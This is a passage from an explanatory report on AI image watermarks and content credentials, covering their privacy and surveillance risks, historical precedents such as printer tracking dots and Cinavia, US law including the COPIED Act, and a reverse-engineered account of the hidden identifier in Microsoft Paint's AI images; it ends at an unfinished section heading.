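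Watermarks with a private decoder make the problem harder to avoid. If a manifest is still attached to a file, a program on the reader's own computer can do much of the checking. To check for SynthID, a reader has to send the picture to Google. TrustMark's decoder is open, but she must still contact a server to look up the number it extracts. Even an origin-only mark protects only the person who made the picture, not the person checking it.

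### The chilling effect

People who think someone can trace their pictures may decide not to make them. This chilling effect can occur without a prosecution or even a working identifier. An employee who wants to mock her boss with an AI-generated picture can't read its watermark, so she can't tell whether it records only the picture's origin or also leads to her account. If she hears that one image service identifies its users, she may stop trusting the others.

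The argument that covert identifiers have a chilling effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI image watermarks. A secret identifier deters nobody until people learn about it, so disclosure could increase the chilling effect at first. This doesn't justify secrecy, because a user who doesn't know about the mark may take a risk she would otherwise have avoided. But disclosure alone won't solve the problem, and people also need a service that leaves the identifier out.

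### WITNESS's seven scenarios

WITNESS developed many of these concerns in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report it launched on 8 July 2026. Drawing on a separate technical research paper, it constructed seven adversarial scenarios in which somebody uses the system to expose or monitor people. Security engineers often choose a person to protect and someone who wants to harm that person, then look for a sequence of steps the system allows the attacker to take to do so.

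Techdirt describes a scenario in which an organisation that documents war crimes keeps its name off footage from a conflict zone because it knows the risks. The footage still carries a signature from the software that produced it, because C2PA relies on that software to sign the provenance record. The organisation then sends the footage to an international monitoring body, and the footage enters a semi-public record.

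An organisation might publish footage anonymously from a dangerous country but put its own name on videos from safer ones, as courts and monitors prefer. If both carry the same tool signature, its public archive shows which software it uses. Companies have built searchable indexes of manifests from across the web. A government that already knows which groups have staff in the area could search for the signature in the anonymous footage and find the organisation's archive.

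The signature alone doesn't prove who filmed the footage, since other people use the same software. It reveals more when fewer of them could have been there. If 400 organisations use the tool and two have people in that region, the government has two suspects. The signature would be almost useless for identifying anyone if every phone in the country used the tool. WITNESS's fictional organisation used a tool with too few users to keep it anonymous, and had itself published the incriminating material used for comparison.

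Scenarios like this show that something could happen, but not how often it does or will, and having seven of them doesn't make any one more likely. This one also depends on large indexes of manifests, and Kaye and Dixon found in 2025 that few outside repositories of C2PA metadata existed. But statistics on harm would only exist after people had been hurt. Companies are still designing these systems, and a dangerous default is easier to fix before millions of people have installed it.

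The report is about signed metadata. Masnick's headline refers to AI watermarks, and he describes C2PA as the standard most companies use for "non-text watermarking", but the filmmaker's name is in a manifest and no pixel mark identifies her. If she had known the name was there, she could have removed it by taking screenshots or stripping the metadata.

### Which risks apply to marks in pixels

Some of WITNESS's concerns don't apply to an ordinary AI image watermark. A generator marks only the pictures it makes, so camera footage has no such mark unless someone runs it through an AI tool. The filmmaker and the war crimes investigators would mostly be safe. A watermark is also too small to hold a detailed history of places and edits. If a service has hundreds of millions of users, an origin-only mark barely helps identify any one of them. But a mark from a tool with 400 customers could narrow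 the search in the same way as the tool signature.

The risk returns when the investigators edit their footage with AI. Suppose one of them uses an AI tool to replace a witness's face with an invented one, so that soldiers can't recognise him. If the tool adds a watermark with a user identifier, the edited picture contains a link to the investigator's own account.

She will also find a hidden identifier harder to remove than metadata. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a digital signature should fail if anyone alters the document, while a watermark for AI content should survive considerable alteration. A screenshot that removes her metadata would therefore leave the identifier in place. A careful user can open a Content Credentials manifest and read her own name, but if the watermark's decoder is private, she can't tell whether there is anything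 to remove.

Watermarks and manifests are most dangerous in combination. Suppose a photographer's software stores a manifest with her location in an online repository and adds a watermark that points to the stored copy, so that the metadata can be recovered if the file loses it. She deletes the location from the manifest in her file before publishing, but the watermark remains, and a search with it may find the earlier version. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" if a repository allows such searches.

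Susser and colleagues suggest another use for watermarks that avoids most of these problems. A music service or social network could use them to estimate how much of its content comes from AI, and the marks would need to record only the content's origin. The researchers compare this to testing wastewater, which can show how far a disease has spread in a city without testing each resident.

### C2PA's reply, and the critics' answer

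C2PA's defenders can point out that nobody has to give a name. C2PA's explainer describes the system as opt-in and says the core specification covers a file's history, not the identities of the people involved. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to add names to the separate CAWG specifications. People can also remove sensitive statements. In one of C2PA's examples, someone films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights group. The group deletes the information about who filmed it, and the credential can still help get the footage into court.

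C2PA also looked for possible harms before it released version 1.0. Its task force adapted a method from Microsoft and another from the consultancy BSR. It listed the groups the system might affect, including people who never use it, and asked how misuse could hurt each one. Drawing on WITNESS's work around the world, it rated each harm's severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact, then consulted outside groups that might suffer most. The resulting table, C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, includes the danger that C2PA data could be used to strengthen surveillance and to infer criminal intent from people's past records. The task force rated this danger "high" on four of the five measures and "moderate" on the other.

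C2PA and its critics both recognize the danger, but they disagree about how much protection C2PA's guidance provides. C2PA tells developers to get a creator's consent before collecting provenance data, but it can't force them to. Kaye and Dixon quote the American standards agency NIST, which warned that a careless or malicious toolmaker could expose people's information while claiming to promote transparency. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told them that anyone who wants to mandate how the system works can do so, although C2PA advises against putting such details in policy.

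Redaction has limits as well. Kaye and Dixon found that users can't remove statements about actions, such as a crop or the insertion of a watermark, because C2PA considers them essential to the file's history. When someone removes another kind of statement, the manifest records the redaction and usually the type of information removed. In a dangerous place, a note that someone removed a location might itself attract attention.

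Laws could make using these credentials less voluntary. WITNESS argues, in a passage reproduced by Techdirt, that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before they can publish with verified credentials. The specifications wouldn't need to change, and the software couldn't distinguish this from a legitimate use. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term threat is a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA credentials to fight deepfakes without understanding what else the requirement would enable. Masnick expects that governments that already make people prove their identity to view some websites will find it easy to demand the same from people who publish.

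Pressure can also come from customers and audiences. The fictional filmmaker used the software because her distributors insisted. In its explainer, C2PA asks whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials and answers "Maybe". It adds that it doesn't want to create a two-tier system. But a photographer whose unsigned work looks suspicious is less free to refuse than the word "opt-in" implies.

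C2PA can convincingly rebut the claim that its standard requires people to identify themselves. Its answer to concerns about defaults and mandates is much weaker, because it depends on companies and governments following advice. None of these protections covers an identifier that a company puts in an image's pixels without telling anyone. The user has no consent screen and no list of statements to delete, and the company doesn't have to use C2PA at all.

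### The printer dots

Covert identifiers have already been used on printed pages. In November 2004, PC World reported that several manufacturers of colour laser printers were hiding serial numbers on every page, and that governments used them to catch counterfeiters. Most people who owned the printers did not know. EFF asked supporters around the world to print test pages and send them in so its researchers could compare pages from different machines and times.

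In October 2005, EFF published a guide to reading the marks from Xerox's DocuColor printers. The printer covers each colour page with copies of a small grid of yellow dots, which are almost invisible on white paper but show up under blue light and a magnifying glass. The grid has 15 columns and 8 rows, and each position holds one bit, with a dot for one and a blank for zero. One row and one column are for error checking, leaving 98 bits. The printer uses some of these to record its serial number and the date and time of printing, to the minute, and leaves others empty.

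The printer's serial number works like a user identifier in an AI image. It is the same on every page from that machine, so two anonymous letters with the same number probably came from the same office. To find the owner, an investigator needs a record that connects the number to them, such as the manufacturer's sales or service files. The US Secret Service confirmed to the Washington Post in 2005 that the dots existed and said they were only for fighting counterfeiters. Nothing in the dots enforces that limit, and they appear on leaked memos and political leaflets as well as forged banknotes. EFF objected that the government and manufacturers had arranged the marking without telling the public.

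People often cite Reality Winner's case as proof of what the dots can do. Winner worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2017 she printed a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept showed a copy to the government while checking the story, and published images of the document on 5 June. Robert Graham, a security researcher, enhanced the yellow dots in the published file and decoded them. They encoded a printer's serial number and a print time of 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017.

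The dots were therefore in the document, and their date matches the one in the FBI's sworn statement. But FBI agents had already questioned and arrested Winner on 3 June, two days before Graham could see the file. Their statement describes finding her another way. The copy appeared creased, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a check of their computers found that only Winner had email contact with the news site. The statement doesn't mention dots. Investigators had the copy and may have looked at the dots, but there is no public evidence that they did or needed to.

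The NSA case is better evidence about the records that link a document to a person. Once investigators had a list of everyone who had printed the report, they had only six people to check. An AI company's log of who generated which picture could be just as useful to them. The NSA searched its print records using the report's title and contents. For a picture copied from an anonymous account, investigators could search the company's log using a hidden identifier instead.

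The dots were also easier to decode than modern watermarks. EFF could work out the code because the pattern was fixed and anyone could print test pages and look at them through a microscope. In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined pages from 141 printers and released free software that hides the dots among extra ones. A neural network like SynthID's changes its pattern with each picture, and a public detector that reports only whether a mark is present does little to help outsiders learn what the payload means. If an AI company started to identify its users this way, researchers might take much longer to notice.

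### Whether anyone has been identified

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone tracing a person through the watermark in an AI image. WITNESS describes fictional victims, and Kaye and Dixon, like C2PA, describe harms that could happen. The lack of documented cases is a serious gap in the critics' argument, especially since sexual deepfakes have many known victims whom identifiers might help.

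Secrecy would also produce this kind of gap. A company that identifies a customer under a court order has little reason to announce it, and the customer may never learn how the police found the account. Court papers might mention only the account records. Similarly, the statement against Winner would read the same whether or not anyone at the NSA had looked at the dots.

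## Watermarks as a means of controlling use

A watermark can control how people use a picture only if software, such as an image editor, a printer's software or an upload page, has a detector for the mark and a rule for what to do when it finds one. A picture whose pixels carry the message "do not edit" still opens normally in any program that doesn't look for the message. Technical measures that limit how people copy, edit, play or share a file are called digital rights management (DRM).

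A watermark's payload can include a rule for how the picture may be used. Cao and colleagues list a "policy tag" among the messages a watermark can carry, and two bits would be enough for four instructions, such as free use, no editing, no AI training and no use at all. But control is also possible without a rule in the payload. A printing service could reject every picture from Google's generator by checking for a mark that records only the picture's origin. Such a mark protects people against tracing but not against this kind of control. The service could also change its rule in a software update, and the new rule would apply to pictures that people made years earlier.

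No publicly documented AI-image watermark seems to make software refuse to open, edit or upload a picture, although Microsoft Paint restricts file formats. The evidence about this kind of blocking comes from music, films and banknotes. An AI company may use watermarks to keep AI images out of its own training data, but that doesn't restrict anyone else.

### Ownership, leaks and blocking

A photo agency can use a watermark to show that a picture came from its collection, and Fernandez mentions that news photos carry such marks. Every copy can carry the same mark, and nobody needs to read it until there is a dispute. The mark is evidence of who added it, and that may not be the photographer. A thief could add his own mark to a stolen photograph, and the photographer would then need other evidence, such as an earlier copy without the thief's mark.

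Tracing a leak requires a different mark in each copy. Fernandez describes cinema watermarks that can identify the theatre where someone secretly recorded a film, and even the seat and time. The film plays normally, and any consequences come later. A user identifier in an AI image applies the same technique to someone who made the image herself and may not know it is marked.

Watermarks can control use by triggering an immediate block. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks*, a film industry paper, contrasts this "active" protection with the "passive" tracking of forensic watermarks. The detector has to be on the user's device or in a service they rely on, and it acts before anyone has considered whether the use is lawful. Errors are therefore more serious, because a false positive would stop someone from opening an unmarked photograph.

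### What rights holders want

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing on her website with her name and licence terms in the metadata. Someone takes a screenshot, which doesn't keep the metadata, and posts it elsewhere. An AI company then collects that copy for training and has no easy way to find out who made the drawing or what she charges. A watermark that survived the screenshot could lead the company to her terms.

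Creative industries want the law to support such marks. The most prominent American proposal is the COPIED Act, a Senate bill that would restrict the removal of provenance information and AI training on works that carry it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* (2025), Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), complains that leading technology companies refuse to share basic information about their training while profiting from unlicensed recordings. A songwriters' association welcomes the option of suing in a local civil court, which its members could more easily afford.

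Creators already have some ways to say "do not train". A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but the request doesn't cover copies of the site's pictures elsewhere. Content Credentials can attach a creator's wishes to the image file. According to Kaye and Dixon, the Creator Assertions Working Group's work includes consent to AI training. European Union copyright law lets rights holders opt their online works out of commercial data mining if they do so in a machine-readable way. All these signals are easier to lose than a watermark, which could contain the instruction or point to it.

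A "do not train" watermark would still be only a request. To honor it, an AI developer would have to run the right detector on every picture it collected, perhaps billions of them, and discard the marked ones. If a dozen companies sold incompatible marks with private decoders, even a willing developer would struggle to comply. Metadata is much easier to check when it is present, so creators would do better to use both.

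Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their output, and a watermark could help the companies find out who has done so. Fernandez tested this with text. A text watermark makes a language model slightly favour certain words in certain contexts. A second model trained on that text can pick up the same preference, which a statistical test can then look for. The company only needs to recognise its own watermark, so it doesn't have to identify users.

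A company may struggle to use watermarks to show that a competitor trained a model on its images. Many image generators train on compressed versions of pictures, and the compression can remove a faint watermark before the new model learns it. Even a clear trace of the watermark wouldn't show how the competitor obtained the pictures, because marked images are now so common that a developer who collected pictures from the public web would almost certainly pick some up by accident. The company would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the competitor had deliberately copied its model.

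### Lawful uses that software can't recognise

The law sometimes lets people use others' work without permission. American courts call this fair use, and whether it applies depends partly on why someone is using the work. EFF, criticising automated copyright filters, points out that a music critic may need only a few seconds of a song, while a parody may use the whole piece. A filter detects only that the material matches and can't recognise this difference as a person can. EFF cites Topple Track, a service that sent improper copyright complaints about Beyoncé's authorised music store and a New Yorker article about patriotic songs.

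An image editor that obeyed watermarks could not distinguish legitimate edits from misuse. A journalist might want to crop an AI-generated campaign poster to show readers a fake crowd in the background, a cartoonist might want to parody it, and an archivist might want to repair a damaged copy. Their copies would carry the same mark as the copy of someone who planned to sell the poster as his own, so a "no editing" rule would stop everyone whose software obeyed it.

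Someone who thinks a restriction was wrongly applied to their picture may be unable to challenge it if the decoder is private. The detector might have detected a watermark in an ordinary photograph that has none. The picture might also carry a forged mark, since anyone who learned to copy a "no editing" mark could put it on a rival's work.

Critics also worry about the power this gives to whoever controls the detector. If print shops and image hosts accepted only software that enforced a watermark's restrictions, the detector's owner could decide which companies got a licence and what they paid. Open-source editors would be especially disadvantaged, because publishing their code would reveal the secret decoder. This is a prediction, since no such market exists for AI images, but it did happen to some extent with Blu-ray players.

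### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

The RIAA brought technology companies together in 1999 to form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI). They planned to put watermarks in songs and have music players obey them. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case* gives the example of a record company limiting how many copies a player would make of a song. EFF objected that such rules blocked most kinds of fair use and would still apply after the copyright expired. It also argued that nobody could write fair use into the specification, because judges decide it case by case.

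In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to try to defeat its proposed technologies. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, led a team that succeeded. A research workshop accepted the team's paper for presentation in April 2001. On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten and sent copies to the workshop's organisers and Princeton officials. In the letter, published by EFF as *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (Oppenheim, 2001), he urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were "destroyed".

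Oppenheim argued that the contest's terms allowed people to attack only the sample files, and only as part of the contest. One of the watermarks, made by Verance, was already in commercial use, and he said the paper would help people remove it. He warned that publication could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law against breaking technical protection. The team withdrew the paper the day before its presentation.

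On the day Felten had been due to speak, Oppenheim said in a statement that SDMI had never intended to sue, as Salon (2001) reported. EFF went to court anyway on behalf of the team and USENIX, a computing association that had agreed to publish the paper. The team presented it at a USENIX conference that August, and a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the researchers chose not to appeal because the government and the recording industry had assured them that the threats would not be repeated. In a statement archived by the Politech mailing list, EFF's legal director, Cindy Cohn, complained that the government and the industry couldn't even agree on what the DMCA meant.

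EFF represented Felten, so its account is partisan, but Oppenheim's letter leaves little doubt about the threat. The letter delayed the research by four months, although no court ruled that publication was illegal. AI watermarks depend on the same kind of outside testing, and a company could send a similar letter today. The comparison is weaker for controlling use. SDMI's members wanted to restrict songs that record companies owned, and the restrictions would have worked only on devices built to obey them. An AI company often has no copyright in its customers' pictures, and almost any computer can open them.

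### Cinavia

Verance later developed Cinavia, an audio watermark for films. Studios add it to the soundtrack, and it is meant to survive copying, conversion to another format and recording with a camcorder. A Blu-ray player checks the soundtrack for the mark as it plays a disc. According to the Cinavia website, the player may stop the film or mute the sound, depending on which code it finds and what the user is doing. It then shows a message explaining why.

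Manufacturers had little choice about including the detector, because the body that licenses Blu-ray's copy protection made Cinavia a condition. According to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017), the requirement has applied to all Blu-ray players since February 2012. A watermark can therefore control use across an industry for many years if every manufacturer needs a licence from the same organisation.

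Cinavia can also affect people who aren't pirates in any ordinary sense. Its website acknowledges that players may restrict home movies that contain the soundtrack of a professional film. The player can't determine whether a short extract in a family video is lawful. Sony's *Cinavia Message Code 1 or Cinavia Message Code 3 appears when playing* tells customers that the player isn't faulty and refers them to the shop or website that sold the film. These customers at least learn that a watermark caused the problem, whereas people using an image editor with a hidden rule might not.

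Blu-ray's licensing body controls players, but no organisation has similar control over image software. Anyone can write a program that opens JPEG files, so a user whose editor refuses a picture can switch to a different editor. Large social networks are a closer match to Blu-ray because they could check every upload on their own servers, and a user who wanted to reach a network's audience could not avoid the check by switching programs.

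### Banknotes

Image software already blocks some pictures. In 2002, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified a pattern of five small rings, which he called the EURion constellation, that stops some colour photocopiers from copying banknotes. Adobe then built a banknote detector into Photoshop CS at the request of a group of central banks, which supplied the software. Adobe didn't advertise the feature and confirmed it in January 2004, after customers had encountered it. Tests by Steven Murdoch, another Cambridge researcher, indicated that Photoshop responded to a hidden digital watermark rather than the rings.

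The detector could hinder lawful work. American rules allow colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and well below or above actual size. A designer preparing a large poster of a dollar bill could comply with those rules and still find that Photoshop wouldn't open her scan, because the program couldn't determine what size she would print it.

Photoshop's block on banknote images is the closest precedent for AI images, because a general-purpose editor checked for a hidden mark that its users didn't know about, and no law required Adobe to include the check. But central banks issue few designs, and hardly anyone defends counterfeiting. There is no similar agreement about what people may do with AI images, so a company that blocked such images would have to choose between many conflicting interests, and its customers would be more likely to object.

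If companies start to block marked AI images, they will probably begin with uploads. A photography competition that bans AI images could use a detector to reject entries, and a stock photo library could do the same. Both are already entitled to turn pictures away. Popular image editors seem much less likely to refuse to open marked pictures, since AI companies want people to edit them. Laws that require companies to add marks would make blocking easier, because detectors could find marks in more pictures.

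### What American law says about removing a mark

The DMCA added two relevant sections to the US copyright statute. Section 1201 bans people from bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans the sale and distribution of tools for bypassing access or copy controls. An ordinary AI watermark doesn't control access or copying, so removing it shouldn't violate this section.

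The question would be harder if a mark made an editor refuse to open a picture, because the picture's owner could then argue that the mark controls access to it. That argument looks weak if the file opens in every other program, since the mark then restricts only people who use that editor. Section 1201 also doesn't generally require manufacturers to make their products respond to any particular protection measure, so the developers of a free editor could leave the detector out.

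Where section 1201 does apply, it can restrict uses that copyright law would otherwise permit. The Copyright Office runs a regular process to decide on exemptions. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026) lists security research, repair, preservation and accessibility among the reasons for them. EFF complained in the Felten case that these exemptions cover the act of bypassing a control but not the tools needed to do it.

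Section 1202 is more relevant to marks that record origin. It protects "copyright management information", which includes the names of a work's author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that lead to this information. A watermark pointing to a manifest with an illustrator's name and licence could qualify. A mark that records only that Google's AI made a picture probably wouldn't, because it names a tool, not an author or owner. The definition also excludes personal information about a work's user, so a hidden user identifier might not qualify unless the user is also the author.

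Removing the information breaks the law only if the person does it intentionally and has reason to know that it will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against photographers who had sued CoreLogic, a property data company whose software removed metadata from their pictures, because they hadn't shown that CoreLogic knew or should have known that this would lead to infringement. Someone who removes a user identifier from her own picture to stay anonymous would have an even stronger defence.

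Both sections depend on copyright, which many AI images may not have. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". An image generated from only a short prompt may have no copyright for the watermark to protect. A photograph that a person took and then edited with AI is different, because the original photograph still has an author. A watermark doesn't show how much of the work a person did, so a program that blocked every marked picture would restrict images that anyone is free to copy.

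### The COPIED Act

The U.S. Congress's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, would require companies that sell tools for making or editing content to let users attach provenance information. If a user did so, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make the information hard to remove. These duties would begin two years after the bill became law. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich first proposed the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025.

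The bill would prohibit individuals from knowingly removing provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms could not remove the information for any purpose, or hide it from users by separating it from the content, unless they were doing research to improve their own security. The bill has no exception for privacy, so a social network that deletes location data from uploads to protect its users might have to stop if that data is part of a picture's provenance.

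Unlike section 1202, the removal ban doesn't depend on copyright. Section 1202 already prohibits some removal of provenance information, although the sponsors say in their press release that no current law does. But the bill would fill a gap for AI images that have no human author. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could act against someone who removed a mark from one of those images to deceive people. Only owners of "covered content", a term tied to copyright's definition of a work of authorship, could bring private lawsuits.

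The training ban would do the most to turn a record of origin into a control on use. Nobody could knowingly use a work with provenance information for a commercial purpose to train an AI system or generate AI content without the owner's express consent. An artist could reserve her work by attaching any provenance information, even without a "do not train" instruction, and could sue a company that ignored it.

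Supporters see this as a fair response to companies that have taken creative work without asking. Cantwell says it would put journalists, artists and musicians "back in control of their content". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA hopes traceable content will help victims of deepfakes identify those responsible. The RIAA, which once threatened Felten over a watermark, now supports the bill as a way to enforce creators' rights.

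Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for users' rights, opposed the 2024 version because it thought the bill would override fair use. It warned that a book reviewer could break the law by quoting a marked book and running the review through an AI spelling checker. That example is implausible under the 2025 text, which covers content that algorithms have "significantly modified". The group's concerns about AI translation, documentaries and parody are more convincing, since people increasingly use AI to make all three. The bill contains a clause against weakening copyright owners' rights but no matching protection for fair use.

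In *The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison Pill*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argued that the 2024 bill would favour the largest AI companies because they can afford licences and lawsuits. It supported the work on standards but wanted Congress to remove the liability for training. Separating the two seems sensible, because people can benefit from knowing where a picture came from whether or not the mark also restricts AI training. Otherwise, a tool's automatic label might change the legal status of artists' work without their asking for it.

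The bill poses less risk to academic security researchers than to platforms. An academic who removed watermarks in a laboratory wouldn't normally be furthering a deceptive practice, and the bill doesn't ban publishing removal methods or distributing tools. But a social network that removed another company's marks to measure their strength might not be able to show that the work improved its own security. Content owners could also threaten to sue, and in Felten's case, a letter was enough to make researchers withdraw a paper.

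The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee on 12 August 2026, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026). Blackburn copied its main provisions into a much larger discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would also declare that unauthorised AI training isn't fair use. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported in March that she hadn't formally introduced the draft, and Giella still described it as a discussion draft in late November.

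The White House, by contrast, said in March 2026 that training on copyrighted material doesn't break copyright law and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, Giella reports. The COPIED Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

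## What deployed watermarks carry and what users are told

The companies that hide watermarks in AI images choose what goes into the payload and have said little about it. Google and OpenAI add their watermarks on their own servers, where outsiders can't examine the encoder. Microsoft adds some of its watermarks on customers' computers, and in August 2026 a software developer reverse-engineered the program to see what it writes.

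### How Microsoft Paint marks a picture

The developer, Xusheng Li, works at Vector 35, which makes software analysis tools. In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Li (2026) explains that he found a file called Watermarker.dll while looking into how Paint's AI features worked. He already knew that Paint could stamp a small Copilot logo on AI images, but at 1.67 megabytes the file seemed far too big for that job. Anthropic had just announced a hidden watermark for text written by its Claude models, which prompted Li to have an AI model check the file for an invisible watermark too, and the check found one.

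When a user asks Paint to generate an image on a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a chip designed to run AI models, Paint first sends the prompt and chosen style to a Microsoft server, which checks them for forbidden content. The server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the prompt, and a second identifier called the watermarkId, which is a 16-byte GUID (globally unique identifier). A copy of Stable Diffusion on the user's computer then generates the image, and Watermarker.dll writes the watermarkId into the pixels. Li worked much of this out from the code and, according to the security news site CyberInsider, also reproduced Paint's requests to the server.

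Watermarker.dll doesn't write the identifier by itself. It builds an 18-byte message,

$$76\;\|\;g_1,g_2,\dots,g_{16}\;\|\;\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16} g_i\Big)\bmod 256,$$

where $g_1$ to $g_{16}$ are the bytes of the identifier and the bars mean that one part follows another. The first byte never changes. The last is a checksum, the remainder after dividing the sum of the identifier's bytes by 256. Software that reads the mark can repeat the sum, and a single misread bit anywhere in the message will cause a mismatch, although the checksum can't show which bit is wrong. A random string would pass both checks about once in 65,536 tries.

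The message is 144 bits long, and the encoder places each bit at least three times, presumably so that a decoder can compare the copies if an edit damages one. It also rounds the usable width and height down to multiples of eight. If it writes one bit in each eight-by-eight block, as the rounding suggests, a 512-by-512-pixel image has room for about 28 copies of each bit. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) reports that the encoder changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels, or 74%, in a test image of that size. The changes are too small to see.

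### The choices Paint leaves out

Paint's watermark settings ("Never", "Always" and "Ask every time") control only the logo. The logo was off by default in a test version, according to WinCentral's *Microsoft Paint update adds watermark option for AI images* (2026). Someone who chooses "Never" could reasonably believe that their pictures carry no watermark.

If Watermarker.dll returns an error, Paint withholds the finished picture and reports that the generation failed, so the user can't get an unmarked picture that way. Microsoft's Photos app also passes GUIDs to a copy of Watermarker.dll when people create or restyle images on their own computers. CyberInsider reports that Photos appears able to continue without the mark, so an occasional picture may be unmarked.

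Paint saves AI images only as PNG, JPEG, GIF or .paint files, because those formats preserve Content Credentials. The metadata contains the same GUID as the pixels, so users can read it with software that displays the full manifest. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, so the user can no longer read the GUID this way, but it may still be in the pixels.

### A number for each request

Several news reports misdescribed the GUID as a personal or device identifier. Office Watch calls it "a per image and per user tracking tag", but the number changes with every picture, so it can't be a fixed label for the user. On a security forum, nicolaasjan reposted a news story under the headline *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, which the story doesn't support. The story says only that Microsoft could in theory identify users if it associates each prompt with the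 person who sent it.

DoNews' *微软画图与照片应用被曝嵌入AI图片GUID标识符* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese technology site, claimed that Paint embeds the GDID, a persistent identifier for a Windows device. Investigators had recently used identifiers held by Microsoft to connect online activity to a particular Windows computer, which may explain the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* warned readers not to confuse the watermarks with the GDID. But it understated their function by saying that they merely identify images AI had a role in, which Microsoft could do with the same number in every picture.

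The number Li found identifies a request, so an outsider who reads the numbers in two of the woman's pictures can't tell that the same person made both. In this respect Paint's mark reveals less than a colour printer's tracking dots.

GUIDs that look unrelated could still identify a user. The server could encrypt an account number together with a random value and send the result as the GUID. Each GUID would be different, but Microsoft could decrypt any of them and read the account number without keeping a record that links GUIDs to accounts. Nothing suggests that Microsoft does this, but Li could see only the GUIDs the server returned, not how it produced them.

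Microsoft can also group requests that outsiders can't connect to each other. Office Watch reports that Paint sends the previous prompt's identifier along with the next prompt, which links the prompts in a session. That identifier is separate from the one in the image's pixels, but the server sends both in the same reply.

### What Microsoft tells Paint users

Paint's image generators require a Microsoft account. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* tells users that the company collects device identifiers, user identifiers and prompts to prevent and monitor abuse, and that it doesn't store the images. Microsoft's page on pictures that Paint generates on the user's own computer gives similar information and explains that these features still need the internet for safety checks, so the company did disclose that prompts leave the computer. Both pages also mention the C2PA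 metadata.

Neither page mentions the number in the pixels or how long Microsoft keeps what it collects. According to the security forum story, Microsoft had previously disclosed the watermarking in its documentation without giving details, but a reader of these two pages would learn only about the metadata.

When the server replies to a prompt, Microsoft has the user's identifier, the prompt and the number that Paint is about to hide in the picture. Microsoft could link the three with one extra log entry. Nobody outside the company has shown that such an entry exists, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it does, how long it would be kept or who could search it.

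Microsoft's promise not to store images makes the hidden number more important. If the police bring the company a cartoon, it has no stored images to compare it with, and a search of any prompts it has kept might return thousands of matches. With a linking record, the hidden number would narrow those matches to one.

### InvisMark and the case for a number in every picture

One ordinary reason to number every picture is that recovering lost Content Credentials requires a number specific to the picture. CyberInsider reports that the manifest in one file Li captured lists the watermark as com.microsoft.invismark.1. In October 2025, C2PA added this method to its list of watermarks and fingerprints approved for recovering lost Content Credentials.

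Microsoft researchers Xu, Hu and colleagues (*InvisMark*, 2024) developed a watermark for retrieving a picture's exact record from a database. They considered earlier marks, which usually held fewer than 100 bits, too small for a reliable identifier. InvisMark can hold 256 bits, enough for a 128-bit identifier and error correction. The researchers say work on built-in watermarks has mainly aimed instead to detect AI images or identify users.

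Paint's combination of signed metadata and a matching number in the pixels is also close to what Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommended in January 2026. This is probably the best explanation for the design, but it leaves some details unexplained. Recovering lost metadata requires an online store of manifests, and Microsoft doesn't mention one on its Paint pages. Paint also didn't need the moderation server to supply the number, since any computer can generate a GUID that is almost certain to be unique. There may be an ordinary engineering reason, such as making it harder for a modified copy of Paint to reuse someone else's number. Whatever the reason, the server can match the number to the prompt before the picture exists.

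Paint's watermark appears to be different from the one in the InvisMark research paper, though they share a name. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 DALL·E 3 images to hide the mark, while Li describes a simpler encoder in Paint that spreads copies of each bit across the picture. Microsoft may use "InvisMark" for a family of methods. Xu and colleagues could read more than 97% of the bits after every type of edit they tested, but that figure comes from a different encoder and shouldn't be applied to Paint. Office Watch's claim that Paint's mark will survive cropping and resizing therefore needs to be tested separately.

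### What Google uses SynthID's payload for

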